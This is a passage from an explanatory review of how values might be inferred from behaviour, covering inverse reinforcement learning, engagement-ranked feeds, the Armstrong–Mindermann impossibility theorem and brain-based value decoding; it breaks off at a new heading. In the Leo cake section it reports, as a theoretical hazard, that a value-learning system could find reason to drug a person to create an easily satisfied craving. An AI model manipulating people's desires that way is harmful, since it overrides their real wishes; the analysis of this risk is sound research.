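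The 54% majority, with a margin of 7 percentage points either way, is hard to tell from an even split. The experiment also compared the program with people's guesses about an imaginary walker, not with anybody's actual preferences. When Evans and colleagues left open what the walker knew, many participants instead explained the detour by supposing that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

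Rane and colleagues studied mistakes of that kind. In their example, someone who loves a bakery goes to a fast-food restaurant because the only way to the bakery is through a building they don't realise is unlocked. In simulations on three maps, the walker reached their favourite destination only on the one map where they could get there without such a shortcut. A standard IRL program inferred with high confidence that they preferred the other place. A program that also estimated whether the walker knew about the shortcuts inferred the preference correctly. The judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to the second program's.

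The same approach would keep the observer who watched Fred take the empty box from concluding that he likes empty boxes. But it works only if the researcher has thought of the right mistake. The programs could account for impatience or ignorance of a shortcut because somebody had included those possibilities. *Beyond Preferences* warns that leaving out an important bias can produce wrong inferences. It also warns that a system can't simply learn all of a person's biases from their behaviour, because of an impossibility theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

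### When the person knows someone is watching

The methods so far assume that the person acts as though alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot should therefore learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without learning to seek coffee for itself. The game also gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to teach.

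Someone teaching a robot can make different choices than they would alone. In the paper's example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, so working alone they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as ordinary behaviour would infer that the human prefers staples, but not how strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

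Taken at face value, making one of each suggests that the person is indifferent, which is slightly wrong. But when the person does it to teach the machine, they get a better result than if they had chosen their true favourite. A machine that learns from behaviour therefore needs to distinguish between people's ordinary choices and those meant to teach it. For example, someone who rejects a film to train their recommendations may quite like the film.

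Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Routes chosen to be informative led the robot to better results than routes chosen only for their own reward. The robot did best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

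The game's main assumption is that the human knows their own reward function and that it stays the same. Maya, who hasn't decided between her two bets, has no such function to teach. The solution also assumes that the human and robot can agree on strategies in advance, which the paper calls infeasible in reality.

### Social media feeds

Social media companies apply revealed preference on a huge scale. Many feeds rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to like, reply to or linger over them. If people engage with what they want to see, this ranking should show them more of it.

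Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the feed to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has finished. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted more.

Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive part, "system 1", reacts to each post and sometimes moves straight on to the next. A reflective part, "system 2", decides whether to open the app, and decides whether to stay whenever system 1 has no urge to continue. Four numbers determine what happens:

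- *v* is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could get from doing something else in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post triggers system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The user gains *v* − *W* per post until system 2 has had enough, and then loses *W* per post until system 1 lets go. If the user opens the app at all, the average benefit and the average number of posts viewed are:

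Benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

Posts = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Both terms in the second formula lengthen the session, but the *p* term in the first formula counts against the user. The table below uses invented values, with *v* at 1.3 and *W* at 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 2 |
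| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 0 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

A company that sees only session lengths can't tell the last two feeds apart. If it makes the moreish feed even more moreish, the benefit turns negative and the user's system 2 stops opening the app. Engagement climbs steadily, then drops to zero. In the model, this happens even though the company only wants to make its users happy.

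Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that system 2 is the real person. Without that assumption, the extra scrolling would not count as a loss. Their model also leaves out much of what makes addiction distinctive, such as the way past use changes later desires.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the assumption behind engagement ranking on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without first seeing the feeds. One of the questions was whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

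The figures below compare the tweets the algorithm selected with the most recent ones. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Feelings towards the other side after reading | −0.17 |
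| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments inside Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, which ranks tweets by engagement, than with the most recent tweets. Their revealed preference is therefore for the algorithm. Their stated preferences favour it only slightly across all tweets and go against it on political tweets, so the two kinds of preference conflict mainly on politics.

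Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer that were hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may deliberately prefer to hear from those who agree with them, so what they say they want may not reflect their better selves. But the third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side.

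The study captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also can't fully separate what people want from the algorithm's influence on them. Users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so even the list of accounts they follow partly reflects its earlier selections. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if people form preferences while using a system, a high satisfaction score can't show whether the system respected their wishes or changed them.

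### Whether values fit in a utility function

The methods above that infer rewards all estimate a single number for how good each outcome is. *Beyond Preferences* argues that a single number is the wrong form for human values, even when the observer has perfect data. One reason is that people may have values they can't weigh on a common scale.

Suppose Maya has offers to work as a teacher and as a lawyer, and after much thought she prefers neither to the other. If a utility function described her preferences, the two jobs would have equal scores, and an extra $500 a year from the law firm would make her prefer law. She would probably still be torn, which suggests that the jobs were never equal and that her ranking has a gap. An observer using the noisy-choice formula can't represent this gap, and would record a tie if people like Maya split evenly between the jobs.

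A score also leaves out reasons. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after their health to be there for their children. A ranking records that this person puts health above cake but not that they do so for their children, even though a machine would need that reason to know how to act in a new situation.

Smart and colleagues found that most alignment papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, a habit they trace to economics. Of those papers, 87% used some form of utility maximisation and 90% treated values as measurable. They also report that 53% treated values as fixed and 66% described them "thinly", without social context. These last two figures are less reliable, because the annotators agreed on such questions only about half the time. The 87% is more reliable, though the team's choice of starting papers probably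 raised it too.

Defenders of utility functions reasonably reply that a utility function summarises choices and makes no claim about how people think. It can score whole life histories, so that keeping a promise counts for more than the state of the world afterwards, and it can give weight to honesty, fairness or other people's happiness. A machine that has to act must also rank its options, and one that ranks them in a circle can lose money as Maya did with her bets.

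The reply shows that utility functions can express far more than their critics sometimes allow, but it is less help to a machine trying to learn a utility function from people's choices. Edelman and colleagues object that encoding people's reasons would take an impractically large set of possible situations, and the finer the distinctions between outcomes, the fewer choices anyone will ever make that bear on each of them. Gaps in someone's preferences don't have to lead to losses either. Someone torn between two jobs can avoid a loss by refusing to swap either for a worse version of one they have already turned down.

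*Beyond Preferences* suggests other forms, such as several scores side by side or a range instead of a single number. A system using these could record that Maya rates teaching higher for meaning and law higher for money, and that she hasn't settled how to trade one for the other. It would then have no grounds for accepting the law firm's extra $500 on her behalf.

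## Why choices alone cannot fix what a person values

Leo eats cake every night and tells everyone he is on a diet. He may want to lose weight but lack the willpower, or he may love cake and talk about dieting because his friends approve. Further clues, such as whether he asks his sister to hide the cake, can't settle the question on their own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a record of what Leo would do in every possible situation fits any set of values.

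### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, here scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1. The *planner*, *p*, is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. It includes the person's reasoning, along with their biases, false beliefs and lapses of willpower. Feeding the reward function into the planner produces the person's *policy*, π, which lists what they would do in each situation:

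*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work back to *R*. That is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first one. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner links the two. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function goes into it.
2. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

Nobody believes that people work like this planner, which ignores what they want. But behaviour alone can't rule it out, because the planner predicts every action correctly. Anyone who rejects it relies on an assumption about how people turn wants into actions.

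The theorem assumes the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore cannot help, which makes this problem worse than the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. Maya's morning walks to the bakery did not show what she thought of the park, but an observer could learn more by watching her on days when the bakery was shut.

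A milder ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. Maya might get a burst of pleasure on entering the bakery and lose the same amount on leaving, after allowing for any discounting of later rewards. She would behave the same way without the gain and loss. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because it doesn't change which plans are best for her in the same surroundings. If the observer doesn't know how she plans either, explanations that fit her behaviour equally well can lead to opposite recommendations.

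### Six explanations of the same cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour whatever. Applied to Leo, they are:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Leo values nothing. He eats cake and talks about his diet because that is what he does.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing what he does.** Whatever Leo actually does scores 1, and anything else scores 0. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate score, so Leo always gets exactly what he wants. At noon he wants to announce a diet, and at nine in the evening he wants cake.
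- **The exact negation of the greedy pair.** Whatever Leo actually does scores −1, anything else scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score. Leo hates everything he does and does it for that reason.

The table compares these three explanations with two sensible ones and the reverse of one of the sensible ones. With suitable details for the planner, all six predict the same behaviour, but they imply very different ways of helping the person.

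| Explanation | What Leo values | How he acts on it | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Good health | Pursues it, but gives in to cake | Keep cake out of the house |
| Weak will, reversed | Bad health | Works against it, except when he eats cake | Buy more cake |
| Keeping up appearances | Cake and his friends' approval | Pursues both sensibly | Buy cake and keep quiet about it |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does what he does regardless | Nothing helps or harms him |
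| Greedy | Doing what he does | Always picks the best option | Leave him alone |
| Greedy, reversed | Not doing what he does | Always picks the worst option | Stop him from doing what he would do |

A complete record also covers how Leo would act after a manipulative advertising campaign, or after a drug that made him crave one brand of cake. An observer could conclude that his reward function had always included this brand under those conditions, or that the drug had overridden his values without changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have a reason to drug him, because it can choose a craving that is very easy to satisfy.

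### How badly a system could do

Armstrong and Mindermann take their answer from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on AI systems that receive corrupted information about their rewards. A plan's *regret* is how far its result falls short of the best available, measured by the true reward function. If a system has only behaviour to go on, then whatever plan it chooses, some reward function fits that behaviour and makes the plan's regret at least half of the worst possible.

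Suppose a system has to choose Leo's dinner. Under one reward function, salad is worth 1 and cake −1, and under the opposite one the values are swapped. If the system serves salad, its regret is either 0 or 2. If it tosses a coin, Leo gets 0 on average under both functions, so its expected regret is 1 either way, which is the lowest any plan can guarantee.

The same reasoning works in general. For any plan, the regret under *R* plus the regret under −*R* equals the gap between the best and worst plans under *R*, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that gap. The largest such gap is the worst regret possible.

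The bound describes the worst case, but not how likely it is. Someone who thinks Leo probably doesn't want bad health can expect to do much better than a coin toss, but they must get that probability from something other than his behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to argue that this rule fails when inferring values from choices. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee thought the worst-case result added little to Everitt's but called the point about simplicity novel and important.

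Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument that the degenerate explanations are simple goes like this:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits Leo's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function gives his policy, so a slightly longer program can output the policy.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy one, they are roughly "score 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, then pick the highest score".
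3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

If the simplest pair took a million bits and these steps added 200, for example, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200.

Whatever Leo's real values are, an explanation with all of them reversed also fits his behaviour and takes a program of about the same length. For example, a program that contains "value health at 0.8 and pick the highest score" is about as long as one that contains "value health at −0.8 and pick the lowest score".

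These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the correct explanation of Leo is the one-character program "0". To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for a "reasonable" language, one in which a handful of basic operations, such as running a planner or flipping a sign, take only short programs. Nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable, but these operations take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages.

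They conjecture that a sensible explanation of Leo is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this informally without proving it. If the sensible explanation were instead the simplest, even by a few bits, a strict preference for simplicity would still select it. A sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, while the degenerate ones need no such details. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, which suggests that a sensible explanation contains information that the behaviour lacks. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring values from behaviour without finding one.

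Sceptics can object that Leo's behaviour is complex too. If his brain contained a reward function and a separate planner, the shortest program for his behaviour might just describe those two. The degenerate explanations, which have to include his whole policy, would then be a little longer. Sceptics can also point to physics, where anyone can invent a "law" that merely lists everything that happens, yet physicists still find simplicity a good guide.

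*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, answers the comparison with physics by imagining a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. The theory is silly but harmless, because its users would still make correct predictions. But two explanations of Leo's behaviour can make the same predictions and still lead a system to serve him opposite dinners.

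This reply shows why a wrong choice would matter, but not that simplicity would lead to one. The objection is right that the conjecture remains unproved, but it does less to defend Occam's razor. Even if brains did contain a neat reward function, simplicity would barely favour a person's values over their exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

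### Speech is behaviour too

Asking Leo what he wants cannot show which row of the table is correct, because a complete record of his behaviour already includes everything he would say to anyone, under any questioning. "I want to lose weight" is one more action that his planner produces, and every row accounts for it. If Leo is weak-willed, he is telling the truth. If he is keeping up appearances, he is looking for approval. If he is indifferent, the words mean nothing.

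A system can treat his answer as evidence of what he wants only if it assumes that people usually report their values when asked. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative* assumption, meaning one about the reward function or the planner that a system cannot learn from observation alone. They connect the problem to the philosopher David Hume's point that you cannot conclude how things ought to be from a description of how they are without a further premise.

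An observer can test Leo's sincerity by checking whether he keeps his promises and whether he says the same thing in private. But when his words conflict with each other or with his actions, as they do over the cake, these checks don't show which words or actions express his values.

Some technical work already treats answers as a form of behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) applies the noisy-choice formula to both demonstrations and answers to comparison questions, and recommends estimating separately how reliable people are at each. It finds that overestimating their reliability can badly damage what a system learns. But to estimate how reliably people's answers reflect their values, a researcher must either already know those values in some cases or make an assumption instead.

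Asking Leo what he wants is still useful. It requires assuming that he usually means what he says, but that is much weaker than assuming he always eats what is best for him, and most people would accept it as a starting point.

### Learning people's biases where their goals are known

If an observer knows that Maya is trying to win at chess, her moves show how she plans, including how far ahead she looks and what she overlooks. The observer can then use this to infer her unknown goals in other situations, if she plans the same way there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about beliefs, which researchers can identify from behaviour when they can reasonably treat the reward function as known.

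Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around small grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or overcautious, and others planned perfectly. A program inferred the rewards from their movements, then used its inferences to plan its own route. The table gives the program's score as a share of the best possible score, averaged over all the types of people.

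| What the program had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| An assumption that people plan perfectly | 67% |
| An assumption that people choose noisily | 80% |
| 7,000 examples with known rewards | 90% |
| No known rewards, but a starting guess that people plan almost perfectly | 86% |
| No known rewards and no starting guess | 3% |

In the last row, nothing constrained the planner, and the program learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, as the theorem would suggest. The row above shows that even a rough normative assumption can make a very large difference.

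Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the neural network they used to imitate people's planning was not very accurate. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact model of them scored 98%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87%.

Later work has largely solved this accuracy problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as well as those demonstrations allowed.

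The method needs training examples with known answers, and it needs people to behave in the same kind of way during training and in use. In a grid, the researcher sets the rewards and so knows them. To use the method on Leo, somebody would need examples of people like him whose real trade-off between cake and health was already known, but that trade-off is what is in dispute. Researchers could pay volunteers to pursue an assigned goal, but people may make different mistakes in a paid game than when deciding what to eat at home. Shah and colleagues think it likely that people have different biases in different tasks.

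### When the model of the person is only roughly right

No model of how people plan will ever be perfect, so a lot depends on how much error the method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can survive, given unlimited data:

- A program that assumes perfect planning has no guarantee of finding the right reward function if the assumption is wrong in any way.
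- A program that assumes noisy choice will still learn which behaviour is best, as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other.
- None of the standard models can tolerate a mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about what each action leads to, if the aim is to get the best behaviour exactly right.

The result for noisy choice holds only if the person usually does what is best for them. Leo eats cake every night. Even if this is a mistake, a program that assumes noisy choice will conclude that he values cake most. The result therefore doesn't cover people who keep making the same mistake, and they may need help more than people who slip occasionally.

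Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, explains why this limitation is so serious. A more accurate model of people is always better for a system that only has to match human performance, since it can copy them, but a system meant to do better than people must identify which parts of their behaviour to leave out. Predicting perfectly that Leo will eat cake every night doesn't settle whether the system should buy him another one. For this reason Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

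In his "easy" problem, the system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered the problem wide open. He accepted that simple models of error work well enough for driving from one place to another, but doubted that they could work for designing a city or running a company. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI models trained on human comparisons. The training can produce useful behaviour, but the learned reward function doesn't measure people's welfare unless further assumptions connect the two.

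Researchers disagree about how much harm a small error in the model of the person can do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. But they point out that their proof uses a contrived case, in which the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see.

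Hong and colleagues then proved that under a further condition, the error in the inferred reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further must never make that action attractive again. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Some simple cases violate the condition, but in their experiments, including one with data from real people playing a computer game, small errors in the model caused little error in the inferred reward.

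This means that nearly correct normative assumptions may be good enough, but it doesn't show how to find them. Hong and colleagues assume that an observer who knew the true planner could identify a single reward function from the data. They also measure how far the assumed planner is from the true one. Nobody can do this from behaviour alone, because a very wrong planner can fit the behaviour perfectly when paired with a very wrong reward function.

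Other researchers have looked for ways to act without settling on one explanation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) criticises the common practice of picking arbitrarily among the reward functions that fit. It proposes choosing whatever does least badly in the worst case across all of them. If the system assumes nothing about Leo, this leads back to tossing a coin over his dinner. The approach becomes much more useful if the system can rule out that he wants bad health, because it can then look for a dinner that is acceptable under every remaining explanation.

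A system could also experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) examines whether a system can identify a user's bias from behaviour at all, and discusses active intervention. With Leo, a system might move the cake to a high shelf and see whether he fetches a chair. Experiments like this can help decide between a few named biases, as swapping the plates did for Maya at the buffet. But they can't get around the theorem, because a complete policy already includes how Leo would respond to every possible experiment.

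### Shared judgements about mistakes

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when an action fails. Anyone who sees a stranger pushing a door marked "pull" knows that the stranger wants to get through it. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about such cases must share normative assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes people as seeing preferences in others by instinct, and distinguishes working out what would satisfy someone from predicting what they will do.

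If people share these assumptions, an AI system might learn them. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how much they could help. A system might infer that someone drinks coffee only because they can't wake up without it, and would prefer to drink less. It might similarly infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since someone who tried it would then act as though they wanted it. Both inferences can fit the behaviour, but almost everybody would accept that the coffee drinker may be making a mistake and reject the same claim about people who avoid heroin.

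Shared judgements would also rule out most of the explanations in the table about Leo. Hardly anyone would believe that he values nothing, hates everything he does or is secretly trying to ruin his health. A system that had learned these judgements would have two explanations left, weak will and keeping up appearances, and could ask Leo questions to help tell them apart.

People agree much less about the cases that remain. In Evans and colleagues' doughnut-shop experiment, participants were split almost evenly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A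 system that relied on shared judgements would therefore have to decide whose judgements to use, and whether to take them before or after people had heard opposing arguments.

Relying on majority judgement can also be unfair to unusual people. If Leo gave up a well-paid job to live in a monastery, most of his neighbours might call it a mistake, and a system trained on their judgements would advise him against it. To avoid this, the system would need to give Leo's own account more weight than theirs, which is another normative assumption.

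Shared judgements are still the most promising source of the missing assumptions, because they rule out the explanations under which a system would do the most harm. But they can't reliably settle whether Leo is weak-willed or keeping up appearances. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that how someone reaches a decision might help to distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, provided the observer can tell what each part of the process means.

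## What brain measurements can predict about preferences

Leo's behaviour doesn't show how he came to eat the cake, but measurements of his brain might. Researchers use brain data to predict which snack a person will pick, whether someone likes a picture and which film projects strangers will want to fund. These predictions beat chance, though often by a modest margin. Nearly all come from decoders that researchers trained on people's choices or reports, which limits how far brain data can improve on watching people and asking them.

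### Measuring brain activity and training a decoder

Most of the data come from four methods, whose strengths and weaknesses Donoso (2026) compares in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Method | What it measures | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow brain activity | Fine detail across the whole brain | Slow, costly, and the person must lie still in a scanner |
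| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp | Fast, cheap and wearable | Poor at showing where the activity is |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields that the same electrical activity produces | As fast as EEG, and better at locating activity | Costly and not portable |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity at the brain's surface or in single neurons | Precise in both place and time | Needs surgery and covers a small area |

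Each method produces a long list of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers into a prediction. To build one, researchers usually:

1. Measure a person's brain while they look at many items, and record a label for each item, such as whether the person chose it.
2. Set some of the items aside.
3. Adjust the decoder until its predictions match the labels of the remaining items.
4. Test it on the items they set aside.

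A decoder can memorise its training data, so it should be tested on new data. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, trained a decoder to predict which of two juice rewards a monkey would choose. It was almost perfect on the choices in its training data but only a little over 70% accurate on new ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

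Single measurements are also very noisy. In the fMRI study *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, researchers tried to decode the size of a payoff a person was looking at, but the correlation between the decoded and actual amounts was only about 0.17.

### Value signals

Scans can help predict choices because activity in some brain areas rises and falls with how much a person values what they are considering. Studies repeatedly find this in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deep inside the brain. The first responds to the value of very different kinds of goods, so neuroscientists have suggested that the brain compares such goods in a "common currency".

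These signals can follow an individual's own preferences. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, researchers offered two monkeys a choice between a safe reward and one of several gambles, and recorded from neurons in the amygdala, another area involved in valuation. The neurons responded about equally to the safe reward and to a gamble the monkeys chose about as often, but differently to gambles the monkeys liked better or worse than the safe reward. How the brain combines an option's features into a single value is still poorly understood, according to *Grid-like representations of decision vectors in subjective value space* (2026).

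### Predicting choices without observing any

Smith and colleagues tested whether people's brain activity, recorded while they had nothing to choose, could predict their later choices. Participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks in an fMRI scanner. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and gave them one of the snacks they chose. For each participant, the researchers trained a model on 48 of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the other two, then repeated this with different pairs left out.

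The models did significantly better than chance for just over half of the participants, and for this group they were right 68.2% of the time. They did not reliably beat chance for the other participants, so the expected accuracy for a new participant is below 68.2%.

The researchers cared more about whether they could trust the models' probabilities. If a model gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred choices, about 70 of them should happen. A model that always gives 50% passes this test but is useless, so a good one must also give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The snack models' probabilities matched actual choices fairly well. When the predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8.

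Smith and colleagues did not test whether brain scans add anything to asking people which snacks they like. Asking is much cheaper, but they thought scans might add something because automatic processes that people can't report also influence choices. The method would be most valuable for things nobody buys, such as a pristine coastline. Critics objected that nobody could check a prediction about a choice people never make. The researchers replied that economists often have to extrapolate, and that a method deserves some trust if it works across many related cases.

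Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, give a reason for caution about that extrapolation. They scanned 30 people looking at snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and proposals to protect the environment. Outside the scanner, participants bid for the snacks, chose between the goods, rated how pleasant the activities were and said how much they would pay for the proposals through higher utility bills. Brain activity in the two main valuation areas matched people's preferences for the snacks, goods and activities, but not the amounts they said they would pay for the environmental proposals. The proposals produced less activity there than the snacks did, although people said they would pay more for the proposals.

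The survey answers may not express real values, or people may value the environment in a way that these two brain areas don't reflect. The answers were consistent when researchers repeated the questions, which is some reason to trust them. The scans can't show which explanation is right, because neuroscientists identified these as valuation areas by finding that their activity matched people's choices and ratings. The study could also have missed a weak link, since it used only six proposals. The lack of real payments can't fully explain the result, because the ratings of daily activities didn't involve real payments either.

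### The free-rider experiment

A security guard for an apartment building benefits every resident, including those who don't pay. The residents should hire one if the guard is worth more to them in total than the cost. But if each person's share of the bill depends on how much they say they want a guard, everyone has a reason to understate it. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. They have proved that no rule that relies only on people's reports can always do all of the following:

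- provide the good whenever it is worth the cost
- make honesty the best policy for each person, whatever the others do
- cover the cost from within the group
- ensure that nobody expects to lose by taking part

Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, avoided this result by adding a brain scan. Their rule charges people more when their report differs from what a decoder predicts from their brain activity.

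In the invented case of Maya's building, even a poor decoder can make lying cost more than honesty. Maya values the guard highly. Her share of the bill is $7 if she says so and $3 if she pretends not to care. If her answer alone won't decide whether the building hires the guard, lying saves her $4. But suppose she is also fined $25 whenever her report disagrees with a decoder that is right 60% of the time. She would then pay the fine 40% of the time if she is honest and 60% of the time if she lies, which averages $10 and $15. Lying therefore saves her $4 on the bill but adds an average of $5 in fines.

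In general, a decoder with accuracy *q* makes honesty pay if

(2*q* − 1) × fine > saving from lying

At 55% accuracy, the $25 fine would be too small. The fine has to grow without limit as the decoder's accuracy falls towards 50%, or chance. Honest people also pay fines when the decoder is wrong, so the group has to return the money to its members. The actual rule shares any surplus or deficit equally. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that people who dislike risk might still refuse to take part.

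In the experiment, participants played 50 rounds in an fMRI scanner. In each round, the researchers put them in a group of 5 to 25 people and told them what an abstract good was worth to them, either $0 to $2 (low) or $8 to $10 (high). The good cost $5 per member. Participants then reported a low or high value. The researchers ran the decoder after the session, so participants got no feedback while playing. The decoder used brain activity from the moment a participant saw their value to predict whether it was low or high. The participant's tax depended on both the report and the prediction.

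In an earlier calibration experiment with 14 people, the decoder was right 60% of the time, and the researchers told the 10 participants in the main experiment this. In the main experiment, it was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The participants guessed it would be right 64% of the time. They reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time.

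As a result, the groups got 93% of the greatest possible benefit. The best rule without brain data would get 23%, although this figure comes from a theoretical calculation rather than a second group of participants.

The result shows that a weak signal can support a very effective institution, but we learn little from it about reading values from brains. The participants were honest because they believed in the decoder, and they would have had the same reason to tell the truth if the scanner had been a convincing fake, at least until somebody found out. Krajbich and colleagues note that the rule would work with any signal known to carry information about value, perhaps even pupil size. Their assurance that nobody expects to lose by taking part applies only when the decoder is more than 60% accurate, which it wasn't in the main experiment.

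The experimenters also knew the right answers because they had assigned the values themselves. The decoder may have detected that someone had just read a large number rather than how much they wanted a security guard. For a real guard, the researchers would have no list of true values for training or testing the decoder.

### Forecasting what a crowd will choose

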